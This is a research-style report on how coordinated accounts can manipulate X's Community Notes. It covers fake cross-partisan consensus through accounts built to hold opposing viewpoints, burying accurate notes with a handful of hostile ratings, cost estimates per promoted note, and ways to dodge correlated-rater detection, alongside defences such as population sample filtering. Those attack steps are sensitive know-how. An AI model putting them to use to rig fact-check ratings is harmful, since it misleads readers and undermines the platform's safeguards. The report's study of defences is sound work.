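In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, the system's builders argued that inferring viewpoints from past ratings makes the notes accurate, because people who have often disagreed tend to agree on a note only when it is right. Meta also says its system looks only at contributors' rating histories, and it counts a person's ratings once they have submitted ten.

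The argument holds when people rate honestly, but a rating takes seconds, and nobody can check whether it reflects a real opinion. Someone with two accounts can use one to rate old notes as a left-leaning person would and the other to rate them as a right-leaning person would. The model then gives the accounts opposite rater factors. If both later approve the same note, the model counts this as agreement across the divide.

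In the attack that Selvam and colleagues studied, the accounts first rate existing notes until the model places the accounts at different points along the viewpoint line. They then all rate one target note as helpful. The attack uses the model as designed, so it needs no software bug. The same accounts could support many different notes, unlike the fake profiles in a shilling attack, which are built around one item.

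Even an account that skips the first phase has some influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model's penalties pull a new rater's factor towards zero, so it treats a newcomer as politically neutral until enough ratings accumulate. This default is sensible because an estimate from a handful of ratings would be mostly noise, but it makes a new account look impartial. The model also gives every rater equal weight when it estimates a note's quality after adjusting for viewpoint, so a careless or dishonest rater counts as much as a careful one.

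### What a rating from the other side is worth

If each rater's factor and usual generosity stay fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings. Each rating is a point whose horizontal position is the rater's factor and whose height is the rating minus the global mean and the rater's usual generosity. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note factor. The note intercept is the line's height where the rater factor is zero, the middle of the viewpoint scale. A partisan note has a steep line because one side rates it much higher than the other, while a note that everybody likes has a high, flat line.

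The model's penalties pull the line down towards zero and make it flatter. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that the penalty on the intercept currently has the same effect as about nine extra ratings of zero.

Suppose that 25 honest people have rated a note. Twenty have a factor of 0.4 and all rated it helpful. The other five have a factor of −0.4, and two of them rated it helpful and three not helpful. Selvam and colleagues use 0.17 for both the global mean and an average rater's generosity, so a "helpful" rating has a height of 0.66 and a "not helpful" rating −0.34. With the penalties, the note's intercept is 0.29, well below the display threshold of 0.40. Six more "helpful" ratings would have these effects:

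| Factor of the six added raters | New note intercept |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (same side as the supporters) | 0.31 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.36 |
| −0.4 (the other side) | 0.41 |

Only the last group gets the note displayed. Thirty more supporters at 0.4 would raise the score to just 0.33, and no number of them could raise it above about 0.36. So the model stops one camp from winning by numbers, but six accounts that merely appear to belong to the other camp raise the score more than any number of open supporters could.

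The six fakes are effective partly because only five real people on that side had rated the note. If twenty had, with the same two in five approving, the intercept would still have started at 0.29, but reaching 0.40 would have taken 14 fake opponents at −0.4.

### Can accounts acquire the viewpoints they need?

Selvam and colleagues tested this in simulation with the 126.9 million ratings that X had published by January 2025. An account can imitate a viewpoint only if its owner knows how people with that viewpoint would rate each note. X publishes ratings after a 48-hour delay, so the attacker has to predict those ratings for the newest notes.

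The researchers trained a small neural network to predict a note's factor and intercept from its text alone, without the post it corrects or any pages it links to. They trained it on 426,535 notes written up to September 2024 and tested it on 114,976 notes from November 2024 to January 2025. All the notes had at least 26 ratings, so their factors and intercepts were fairly reliable. The errors clustered around zero, and the researchers describe the accuracy as moderate.

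They then simulated 100 accounts and gave them target factors evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5. Each account rated 100 random notes, choosing the rating closest to the model's prediction for a person with the target viewpoint. When the researchers added these ratings to the data and reran the model, the accounts' factors ranged from about −0.4 to 0.4. This is slightly narrower than the target range, probably because of prediction errors and the penalty that pulls factors towards zero.

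The accounts took up positions across much of the viewpoint scale. Their 10,000 simulated ratings made up less than 0.01% of the dataset, so they did not noticeably change the model for anyone else. The experiment did not test whether X's abuse checks would have flagged the accounts as suspicious. X's rules forbid coordinated manipulation, and its developer terms forbid training outside models on note text, but a determined attacker might ignore both.

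### The Manipulation Resistance Score

Selvam and colleagues measure how hard a note is to promote using a Manipulation Resistance Score, the smallest number of added ratings that would lift the note's intercept over the 0.40 threshold. Finding the exact number would require checking every possible combination of ratings, so they approximate it. A program adds the single rating that would raise the intercept most, fits the line again and repeats until the intercept passes the threshold. The note's score is the number of ratings added.

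The calculation covers notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. In one version, the added raters' factors had to fall between −0.4 and 0.4, the range the simulated accounts had reached. In the other, they could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the range found among real raters. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings would lift over the threshold.

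| Notes with an intercept below | Factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Factors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the paper's cut-off for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's summary gives 10.7%, but that figure depends on more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts acquired, so 7.0% is better supported. The accounts would not need very precise positions, though. When the researchers moved each added rater to a random position within 0.15 of the ideal one, 99% of cases needed at most one extra rating.

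Each row of the table includes the notes in the rows above it, so the last row hides a sharp difference. If about nine in ten notes fall below 0.40, as in the dataset as a whole, then roughly half of those between 0.24 and 0.40 could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. Many of these notes may deserve to be displayed anyway. *Needs More Ratings* looked at 529,847 pending notes that met X's other main conditions and found that 33.7% would reach 0.40 if they received more ratings like those they already had, so a few fake ratings would often only make a note appear sooner.

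The notes in the lower half are more worrying, because honest raters had shown less support for them. The paper calls these notes "lower quality" based only on the model's score, and the researchers did not check whether the notes were false. Their figures show how easily an attacker could change a note's status, but not how many false notes would reach readers.

*Needs More Ratings* separately tested the same model, using X's public data up to August 2026. It sampled 10,000 pending notes, added "helpful" ratings from coordinated accounts, and counted how many notes would become eligible for display. Its copy of the model included several of X's other display rules, such as a minimum number of ratings.

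| Share of pending notes promoted by at most | 1 account | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 32.1% | 69.5% |
| Established accounts | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |

The results for ten accounts are close to those of Selvam and colleagues, even though the two studies used different notes and code. Five accounts rarely succeeded, and twenty usually did. With ten accounts, new ones did better than established ones because the test assumed a worst case, in which the attacker could choose which side a new account appeared to be on. The exact percentages are uncertain because the copy of the model is approximate. At X's own settings, it approved 59.7% of the notes that X's core model had published.

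### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. Suppose that three people with factors of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 have all given a note a rating of 1. Leaving aside the penalties and the raters' generosity, the best-fitting line is flat and the intercept is 1.00. Then someone with a factor of −1 gives it a 0. The four points now fit a line that rises steeply from left to right:

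| | Average factor | Average rating | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four raters | −0.625 | 0.75 | 1.81 | 1.88 |

The new rating lowered the average but raised the intercept by 0.88, to above the maximum rating of 1. All four raters are on the left, so the line has to extend beyond them to reach the middle of the scale. The harsh rating at the far left tilted the line, making it much higher at the middle. In effect, the model's fit implies that the note appeals to the right, since the person furthest left disliked it, and that people in the centre would like it even more than the first three raters did.

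A formula in the paper shows when this can happen. Let f be the new rater's factor, β the sum of the existing raters' factors, and α the sum of the squares of those factors plus a penalty. The new rating r, which is 0 or 1, affects the change in the intercept only through the term

(α − β × f) × r

If α − βf is negative, a rating of 0 leaves the note with a higher score than a rating of 1 would. In the example, α is 0.77 without the penalty, β is −1.5 and f is −1, so α − βf = 0.77 − 1.5 = −0.73. The value can only be negative if the existing raters are close together on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side.

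The real model's penalties make the effect much weaker. With the values from *Needs More Ratings*, the three original raters give the note an intercept of only 0.19, and the hostile rating lowers it to 0.17, as one would expect. The paradox returns with more raters. If ten people at each of the three positions had rated the note 1, its intercept would be 0.41. A hostile rating at −1 would raise it to 0.46, and a favourable one from the same person only to 0.42.

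Selvam and colleagues say that "not helpful" is rarely an attacker's best rating. On X, this trick alone could not get a note displayed, because X also requires "helpful" ratings from both sides. It is still undesirable, because a person who objects to a note may unknowingly help it.

Supporters can also harm a note they like by rating it highly. *Needs More Ratings* explains that a new rating helps a note near the threshold only if more than 0.40 remains after subtracting the global mean, the rater's generosity and the effect of shared viewpoint. If these already predict a rating of 0.8 from a loyal supporter, that person's rating of 1 leaves only 0.2, which can pull a note that has just passed 0.40 back below it. Honest raters therefore can't be sure what their rating will do, but an attacker can work it out by running the published code.

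### What would it cost?

The researchers add up the cost of promoting one note as follows:

cost = model training + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of a rating)

Training the model that predicts note parameters costs almost nothing. Processing the text of every note would cost at most $20 at commercial rates, and one provider's free allowance covers it. X still requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, and the researchers found prepaid American plans for $3 a month. They price a rating at about $0.05, which is ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Anyone may rate any note, so each rating needs one account. For a note that needs ten ratings, the estimate is

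$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

The paper gives 5 to 15 ratings as a typical range, which would cost between about $15 and $46.

This rough figure includes the ten ratings on the target note but not the earlier ratings that gave the accounts their viewpoints. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 notes, so ten accounts would need 1,000 ratings, or about $50 of labour at the same rate. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. If the attacker had to pay for every phone number throughout that time, ten numbers would cost $180.

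Reusing the accounts lowers the cost per note. Ten accounts that promoted twenty notes in a month would cost $30 for phone numbers and $10 for ratings, or $2 per note. However, X looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, so reused accounts are easier to detect. The researchers assume that costs rise in proportion to the size of the attack, although a large attacker might get phone numbers more cheaply or have to spend more on avoiding detection.

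The estimate is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting what an attacker would spend. Accounts make up nearly all of the $30.50, so making each rating slower or more tedious would discourage volunteers while barely affecting an attacker. A stricter identity check would make accounts more expensive but exclude some honest people. Raising the threshold would require more ratings but delay good notes.

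The researchers prefer to make attackers use more accounts for each rating. If only a random 1% of contributors could affect a note's score, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings that count, raising the cost of accounts in the example from $30 to $3,000. X has adopted a defence based on this idea, called population sample filtering, which checks a note's score against ratings that X itself requested.

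### A single line of disagreement

The attack is easier because X's model represents every viewpoint by one number, so the accounts only have to spread out along a line. Selvam and colleagues considered adding dimensions, which could increase the number of ratings an attacker needs. But they worried that the extra dimensions might capture differences in taste, such as writing style or humour, and that the system would then reward notes for bridging those. Goyal and colleagues also doubt that extra dimensions would help. They note that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in voting in the US Congress, and that most raters have rated too few notes for the model to reliably estimate several numbers for each rater.

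More recent evidence suggests that a second dimension exists. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model with two factors for each rater and note, using 212.9 million ratings from X's June 2026 data. The second factor improved predictions of ratings they had held back, while a third added little. They interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

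This finding suggests that some kinds of agreement could mislead a one-factor model even without fake histories. Suppose the first people to rate a note on vaccines come from both the left and the right but share a strong distrust of health agencies. The model might count the note as a bridge because both political sides approved it, although the raters agree on the question that matters most for that note. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

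A two-factor model would be better at recognising such a group. It might also make agreement harder to fake, since the accounts would have to differ on both questions. But the model would still infer both factors from past ratings, so the accounts could get the factors they need by choosing which ratings to give.

### Limits of the evidence

Selvam and colleagues tested only the core model, without the other protections in X's full system. Some of these would hardly affect the attack. For example, X requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, which accounts spread across the scale would provide anyway. X's checks for groups of accounts that rate together are a more serious obstacle, especially to someone who wants to promote many notes.

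The analysis also assumes that nobody else rates the note after the attacker does. In practice, a displayed note attracts more readers and more ratings, so a bad note could soon lose its status unless the attacker kept adding support. This protection starts only after people have seen the note. In some cases, X also keeps displaying a note that reached 0.40 until its score falls below 0.39. New ratings do not always improve the result, either. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), who studied how ratings change over time, conclude that consensus-based fact-checking is vulnerable to polarised rating.

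Other simplifications may make the attack look harder than it is. The program that calculates the Manipulation Resistance Score adds the best rating at each step, which does not always give the smallest possible total. The researchers say a better prediction model and a more careful choice of ratings could reduce the attacker's effort.

The system has also changed since January 2025. According to *Needs More Ratings*, X introduced a second model in November 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has assessed them. This may give attackers another way to get notes published, which the 2025 figures do not cover.

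Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and Selvam is a former intern on the team, so X has an interest in showing that the weakness is limited and has been dealt with. X introduced its new defence before the paper came out, but the paper only estimates how much harder such sampling makes an attack and does not report testing the filter against the simulated attack. However, the researchers published an unflattering result about their own product, and anyone can check the main figures against X's public code and data.

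All of this evidence comes from simulations, and nobody seems to have documented a real case of synthetic consensus on Community Notes. The best-known real operation had a different aim. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates.

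## How can a minority bury an accurate comment?

Keeping a note off a post is easier than getting one onto it. In the attack that Selvam and colleagues studied, the accounts had to appear to come from opposing camps. To hide a note, hostile raters only have to keep its score below 0.40, and they can all come from one camp. Each side therefore has something close to a veto, which organised accounts can use deliberately but which can also result from ordinary partisans rating without any plan.

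### How the veto works

Near the display threshold, a "not helpful" rating counts for more than a "helpful" one. If the rater is politically neutral and of average generosity, a "helpful" rating (0.66) is 0.26 above the threshold and a "not helpful" rating (−0.34) is 0.74 below it, so one "not helpful" rating cancels almost three "helpful" ones.

It also matters which side the rejection comes from. Suppose that 100 people have rated a note, 80 with a rater factor of 0.4 and 20 with a factor of −0.4. With the same penalties as in the earlier examples, the note scores as follows:

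| Ratings | Note intercept |
|---|---|
| All 100 people rate it helpful | 0.58 |
| 10 of the 80 rate it not helpful | 0.52 |
| 10 of the 20 rate it not helpful | 0.38 |

Ninety people approve of the note in both of the last two cases, but X would display it in only one of them. Thirty-one people on the larger side would have to reject the note to hide it. This drawback comes from a rule that stops the larger side from winning by numbers. But Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, credit the switch from majority voting to bridging in March 2022 with reducing polarisation.

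### How few accounts it takes

*Needs More Ratings* also simulated the reverse attack, in which coordinated accounts added hostile ratings to 10,000 notes that X's core model had published.

| Share of published notes hidden by at most | 1 account | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established accounts | 24.4% | 39.9% | 66.4% | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| New accounts | 13.6% | 24.9% | 48.4% | 69.1% | 84.9% |

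Five established accounts could hide two thirds of the published notes but promote only 4% of pending ones. Published notes are easy to hide because most barely qualify. In the paper's copy of the model, the notes that X displayed had a median score of 0.416 and a median of 57 ratings. Two rejections from neutral raters would push a note with those values just below 0.40, the score needed for publication. A third rejection would take it below 0.39, the lower limit that X sometimes applies to notes already on display.

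These percentages are approximate and cover only the core model, so a note hidden by that model might still appear through X's second model. Attackers also have only two weeks before a note's status locks, but they don't need that long, because most people see a post in its first day or two.

Notes often stop receiving ratings within a few days. *Needs More Ratings* examined older pending notes that were rated well enough to be displayed but had too few ratings. Of these, 44.3% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third. A couple of early rejections may therefore keep a note from being displayed, even if nobody intended that.

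### The Indiana University simulation

X's data can't show how many hidden notes deserved to appear, because nobody knows how helpful each one really was. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated notes and raters instead. They gave each note a true helpfulness and political slant, and each rater a level of generosity and a slant. They generated ratings from these values with some randomness, tuning the process until the mix of ratings matched X's: 59.6% helpful, 37.4% not helpful and 3.0% somewhat helpful. Then they ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings and compared the notes it published with the notes that deserved to be published.

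In a small initial test with honest raters, 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes. The suppression rate, the share of genuinely helpful notes that the algorithm never published, was only 1.3%.

The main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, with the ratings spread as unevenly as on X. The average note had 92 ratings, and many had far fewer. The suppression rate was now above 40%, and it passed 80% when raters differed widely in generosity, though elsewhere the researchers give 30–40% for their mildest conditions. Scarce ratings probably explain much of the change, because the model's penalties hold down the scores of notes with few ratings. The dense test also used a narrower range of true helpfulness, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of scarce ratings.

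The suppression rate overstates how poorly the honest system performed. Helpful notes rarely made up more than a fifth of the unpublished ones, since most notes did not deserve publication. Many of the errors were also small. In the runs without hostile raters or bias, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved to be published.

The researchers then made some of the raters hostile. In one set of runs, hostile raters voted honestly on weak notes but rated every note that deserved publication unhelpful. They did not coordinate or favour either side. When about 12% of raters always behaved this way, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

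In another set of runs, hostile raters attacked only notes with a particular slant. Suppressing these notes took more hostile raters, but when they made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published no helpful notes with that slant. The share of targeted notes that it published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while other notes were almost unaffected. Suppression took fewer hostile raters when the honest ones were polarised or chose notes according to slant. Depending on the mix, between 5% and 19% could suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

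The simulation scattered hostile raters at random across the notes, but real ones can choose their targets. Making up 20% of X's roughly 1.3 million raters would take 260,000 people, far more than any known group could recruit. But the median note has only 26 ratings, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, and 5% to 20% of that is one to five people. Truong and colleagues did not test attacks on a single note, but the results in *Needs More Ratings* suggest that a handful of accounts is often enough to bury a note.

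### Why the filter for bad raters fails

In the simulation, X's filter for raters who often disagree with provisional outcomes caught nearly all the hostile raters when they were fairly common but still under about 10% of the total. At about 12%, it stopped working.

The filter fails because it judges raters against provisional outcomes that the hostile raters helped to decide. Suppose 100 raters, evenly divided between the two sides, give a note 90 approvals and 10 rejections. The note scores 0.51 and the model marks it helpful, so the 10 who rejected it look unreliable. If 14 of the approving raters turn hostile and reject it, the note scores about 0.39 and loses its helpful status. The filter then has no evidence from this note that the 14 were wrong. If enough raters do this on enough notes, they appear to agree with the crowd.

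When the hostile raters attacked one side's notes, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even in runs where it caught many of the hostile ones. Truong and colleagues repeated the analysis with the filter switched off and got similar error rates.

X's rules seem to leave another gap. According to the 2024 version of *contributor scores*, a page in X's Community Notes documentation, a rating usually counts towards a person's record only if they made it before the note received its first verdict. Later ratings still affect whether the note stays on display, so someone who waits until a note appears and then votes it down can help to hide it with little risk to their record. If the verdict later changes from "helpful" to "not helpful", ratings made before that change count, and the late rejection may improve that person's record.

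### What the simulation left out

Truong and colleagues describe testing the core model, its two main thresholds and the filter. X's live system also checks for groups of accounts that rate together, which could catch an organised attack. Population sample filtering would not help, because it can only hold a note back. The two-week lock protects only notes that survive that long.

Some of the rules the simulation omits could make suppression easier. X applies extra filters when raters tag a note as incorrect or poorly researched, and hostile raters can also use those tags. The simulation therefore represents the core model's weakness fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how many accounts an attacker would need on X today.

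### The influence of very active raters

The researchers made the simulated raters hostile. On the real site, a small number of people have a large influence simply because they rate so much. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings. Inequality among raters, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 when everyone contributes equally, close to 1 when one person does everything), rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed near that level.

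The busiest tenth of raters split most sharply into two partisan camps and leaned Republican overall. The researchers measured this using 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts that earlier research had labelled Republican or Democratic. They counted a "helpful" rating on a note correcting a Republican's post as leaning against Republicans, and a "not helpful" rating as leaning towards them. Raters also kept returning to the same authors. In the fitted curve, the number of authors per rater levels off at about 428, compared with 970 if raters had picked posts at random.

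This measure can't separate bias from accuracy, because someone who approves corrections to only one party's posts may be partisan or may have seen more false posts from that party. But it shows that the raters who matter most rarely judge both sides' posts the same way.

Nudo and colleagues then reran X's published scoring code without the most active raters. Removing ten people would have taken 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3.0%) off the site, and another 7,768 notes would have lost their "not helpful" status. The researchers also removed 10,000 people, about 0.8% of raters (the paper gives 0.007%, an arithmetic error). The old and new lists of "not helpful" notes then shared 69% of their combined entries.

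The ten people had been helping to keep the 4,587 notes on display, not suppressing them, so the runs show how much the outcome depends on who rates notes. The researchers also lifted the two-week lock, which stops old notes from changing status on the live site. They did not compare these runs with the removal of ten people at random, so some of the notes may have been so near the threshold that any small change to the data would have changed their status. Even so, if 3% of displayed notes depend on ten volunteers, an equally active group voting together could probably do a lot of damage.

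### Five accounts in the 2024 British election

The best-documented real case involved only five accounts. Indicator found that they were protecting posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts connected to the Conservative Party. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which only contributors can see, to argue that the posts were not misleading. Some of these notes had identical text, and two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

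Notes disappeared from 84 Conservative posts at a higher rate than usual. This fits the simulated attacks, in which five accounts could often hide a published note. But the accounts may not have caused all of the losses, because notes on a prime minister's campaign posts attract many real opponents and some would have lost their status anyway. The five accounts also failed to remove some notes, and Indicator found that their objections were not always wrong.

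Nobody has publicly established who ran the accounts. The Conservative Party, the Labour Party and X did not answer Indicator's questions before publication. One enthusiast with five phones or a campaign office could have done this. Indicator says it may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. There may well be other cases that nobody has noticed, because five accounts are hard to spot among millions of ratings.

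### The claim about Harris campaign volunteers

*‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’*, an article in the conservative American online magazine The Federalist, makes a similar accusation about a chat server for volunteers on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. It says that an employee of the Democratic National Committee urged volunteers there to vote down a note on one of the campaign's posts, and that the server had a training module on how to gain the right to write notes. The headline quotes a user of the server.

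The Federalist is a partisan source and published the article during the campaign, so its account of motives deserves caution. The server messages in the article are better evidence that people asked for votes than that the votes had any effect. The article itself calls the effort "largely ineffective" and describes a volunteer complaining that X's safeguards against bias were getting in the way.

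The article also treats the near absence of notes on the campaign's posts as a sign of manipulation, though this is weak evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did find that fewer than 0.1% of the Harris campaign's posts with proposed notes had one on display. But the figure for Elon Musk was also low, at 3%, and notes on divisive accounts are seldom displayed. The study also covered only posts that were still online, so it would have missed any that the campaign deleted after a note appeared.

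### When nobody needs to coordinate

A partisan who believes a false claim gives the same ratings as a saboteur. One such claim concerned the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Posts on X said that officials had added 24,000 votes in one update, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the claim to the Associated Press's automated feed, which updated one group of candidates about a minute before the group that included Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Across both, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

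The claim was easy to check. The county had published its results, and the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, a Trump administration official, reviewed the records and called the claim false. By 10 June, people and AI accounts had written 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim and eight defended it, but X displayed none of the 60.

Nearly all the stalled notes had enough ratings, but their raters disagreed, according to a dashboard at Toronto Metropolitan University that counts these separately from notes with too few ratings. DiResta blames partisan distrust and describes party-line disagreement as a possible veto on basic fact-checks. The counts of stalled notes would look the same if an organised group had also taken part. Evidence of coordination would have to come from the accounts, such as the repeated wording and election-only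 activity in the British case. DiResta does not report any such evidence.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in many countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes and estimated the politics of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament they follow. In every country, the viewpoint line that X's model infers from ratings matched the main political divide fairly well. That is what the designers wanted, but it also means that a claim which splits people along that divide is the hardest to correct. The researchers compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

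| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which hardly anyone wants to defend. The gap in Britain was no larger than in France or Germany, so the five accounts do not stand out in the national figures. But a group that targeted 84 posts would be hard to detect there anyway.

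These figures do not show that X hid accurate notes, because the researchers did not check the notes for accuracy. Election notes may more often argue about opinions, and honest raters on both sides would be right to reject those. Good evidence also seems to help. In the United States, notes that cited professional fact-checkers were displayed 21.3% of the time, well above the average, and the rate was 26.9% when the note's author leaned right. So the veto does not always block every note, although it did in Los Angeles.

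More recent figures are worse. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it examined about the American midterm elections. That figure includes any posts for which nobody wrote a note, so we can't tell from it how often raters were deadlocked.

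Deadlock may also discourage people from writing corrections. *Needs More Ratings* cites research in which authors were far more likely to contribute again if X had displayed their first note. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. X displays corrections of election rumours less often than corrections of scams, so people who correct election rumours probably have more reason to give up.

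## How can a ranking system resist coordinated rating?

To rig a ranking, a group needs accounts, the freedom to choose which comments they rate, and ratings that count towards the score. A platform can make any of these harder to get, but nearly every way of doing so also slows down honest raters or shuts some of them out.

### Making accounts expensive

X's phone check and minimum account age already make an attack harder, and raters also need a clean record, according to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026). An earlier version of that study, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), reports that before newcomers can write notes, they must also reach a rating score of 5, which they build up by rating notes in line with the eventual verdict. This keeps careless people from writing notes, but it doesn't stop a group that only wants to rate them.

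Account checks also don't stop real people from voting on request. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. Raters found the note helpful about three hours after it was written. Then Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its readers to rate it unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its helpful status. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

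Nobody can prove that the appeal caused the change. But if only one subscriber in 10,000 was an eligible rater who complied, the note would have received 16 hostile ratings, and ten are enough to hide most published notes. Each of those accounts could have had its own phone and history, and an owner who rated sincerely.

### Taking away the choice of target

The news forum Slashdot limited its raters long before Community Notes existed. A user can score comments only after receiving "mod points", and the chance of receiving them depends on the user's karma. Other users then judge whether individual scores were fair, and people whose scores are often judged unfair receive fewer points. Oostendorp and Sami explain that Slashdot designed this review to stop people from trading points. But users with mod points still choose which comments to score.

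A stricter system would also choose which comment each rater rates. Selvam and colleagues estimate that a random 1% sample would multiply an attacker's account costs by 100. Each account would have a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample, so an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts, at $3 a month each, to supply ten useful ratings on average.

An attacker with 1,000 accounts gets about ten into the sample on average, but the chance of getting ten or more is only about 54%. A 95% chance would take about 1,570 accounts, or $4,700. However, the same 1,000 accounts would also have about ten members in the sample for every other note, so a group that wanted to influence hundreds of notes could spread the cost across them.

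Ignoring 99% of ratings would leave most notes without a verdict, so X uses a less strict version called population sample filtering. Anyone may still rate any note, but X also asks contributors for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" tab, which Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes as a set of ten posts whose notes need more ratings. The filter recomputes each note's score from the requested ratings alone, and X does not display the note if this score differs from the original by more than a set limit.

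This is a sensible design because it doesn't restrict honest raters and targets the one thing the attack depends on. But the hundredfold figure applies only to the 1% example, and Selvam and colleagues do not report what share of ratings X requests or how much harder the live filter makes an attack. Attackers may also answer requests more reliably than busy volunteers, which would make them a larger share of the sample than of the contributors.

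The random sample can also be small. *Needs More Ratings* used ratings that X had collected by showing notes to people at random, and graded only notes with at least three such ratings. Of 11,498 notes that its proposed rule alone would have added, 635 (5.5%) had that many. X had not displayed these notes, so the ones it does display may have more. In a small sample, one or two dishonest ratings could hide a fake consensus. They could also lower a good note's sampled score enough to block it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

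### X's other safeguards

X's scorer has several more checks around the core model. They differ a great deal in how much they hinder synthetic consensus.

| Safeguard | What X does | Effect on synthetic consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum support | Requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side | None, because the accounts already rate from both sides |
| Most active raters | Recomputes the score without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that fall too low | Little, until the accounts become very active |
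| Correlated raters | Looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often | Strong against reused accounts, weak against fresh ones |
| Waiting period | Holds every new helpful note for at least 30 minutes | Delays it |
| Critical tags | Raises the display threshold to 0.50 if many raters tag problems | Depends on honest raters noticing the problem |

The check on active raters protects against the small number of people who rate very heavily. With about 1.3 million raters, the top 0.1% is about 1,300 people. The accounts in the simulated attack each made 100 ratings to acquire their viewpoints, fewer than the site's average of roughly 140, so this check would not affect them. It would start to affect them if their owner used them on many targets.

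Reusing accounts also exposes them to correlated-rater detection, which Selvam and colleagues consider the safeguard best matched to the attack. X may drop the suspicious ratings, or run the model without them and see which notes' scores change a lot. According to Social Media Today, X later extended the check to coordination between note writers and raters. X announced that the system "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". That wording covers promotion, but it is less clear how the extension treats groups that vote notes down.

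An attacker can make coordination harder to detect by drawing on a larger pool of accounts. If the same ten accounts promote twenty notes, any two of them share all twenty targets, which is easy to spot. If the attacker instead owns 100 accounts and picks ten at random for each note, any two accounts share only 0.18 targets on average. Phone numbers would then cost $300 a month instead of $30, or $15 per note. Detection therefore makes the attack more expensive, perhaps tenfold in this example, but does not prevent it. X may have other clues that the public code does not use, such as shared devices.

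The waiting period is mainly meant to stop notes from appearing and then disappearing. According to X's documentation from March 2025, a model predicts whether a note that has just qualified will soon lose its status. If so, X can hold the note for up to 180 minutes while more ratings arrive. The model's inputs include how the ratings divide by viewpoint, whether they came in a burst, and how people rated other notes on the same post. X tuned it to delay no more than 60% of the notes that keep their helpful status. When the time runs out, X uses the matrix factorisation to decide the note's status, so a note with a fake consensus is displayed if that consensus lasts three hours.

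X also filters out raters who often disagree with provisional verdicts, but in simulation that filter failed once about 12% of raters were hostile.

### Means, medians and capped votes

All of these checks try to recognise bad ratings. Another approach is to choose a scoring formula in which bad ratings can't change a score much, whoever gives them.

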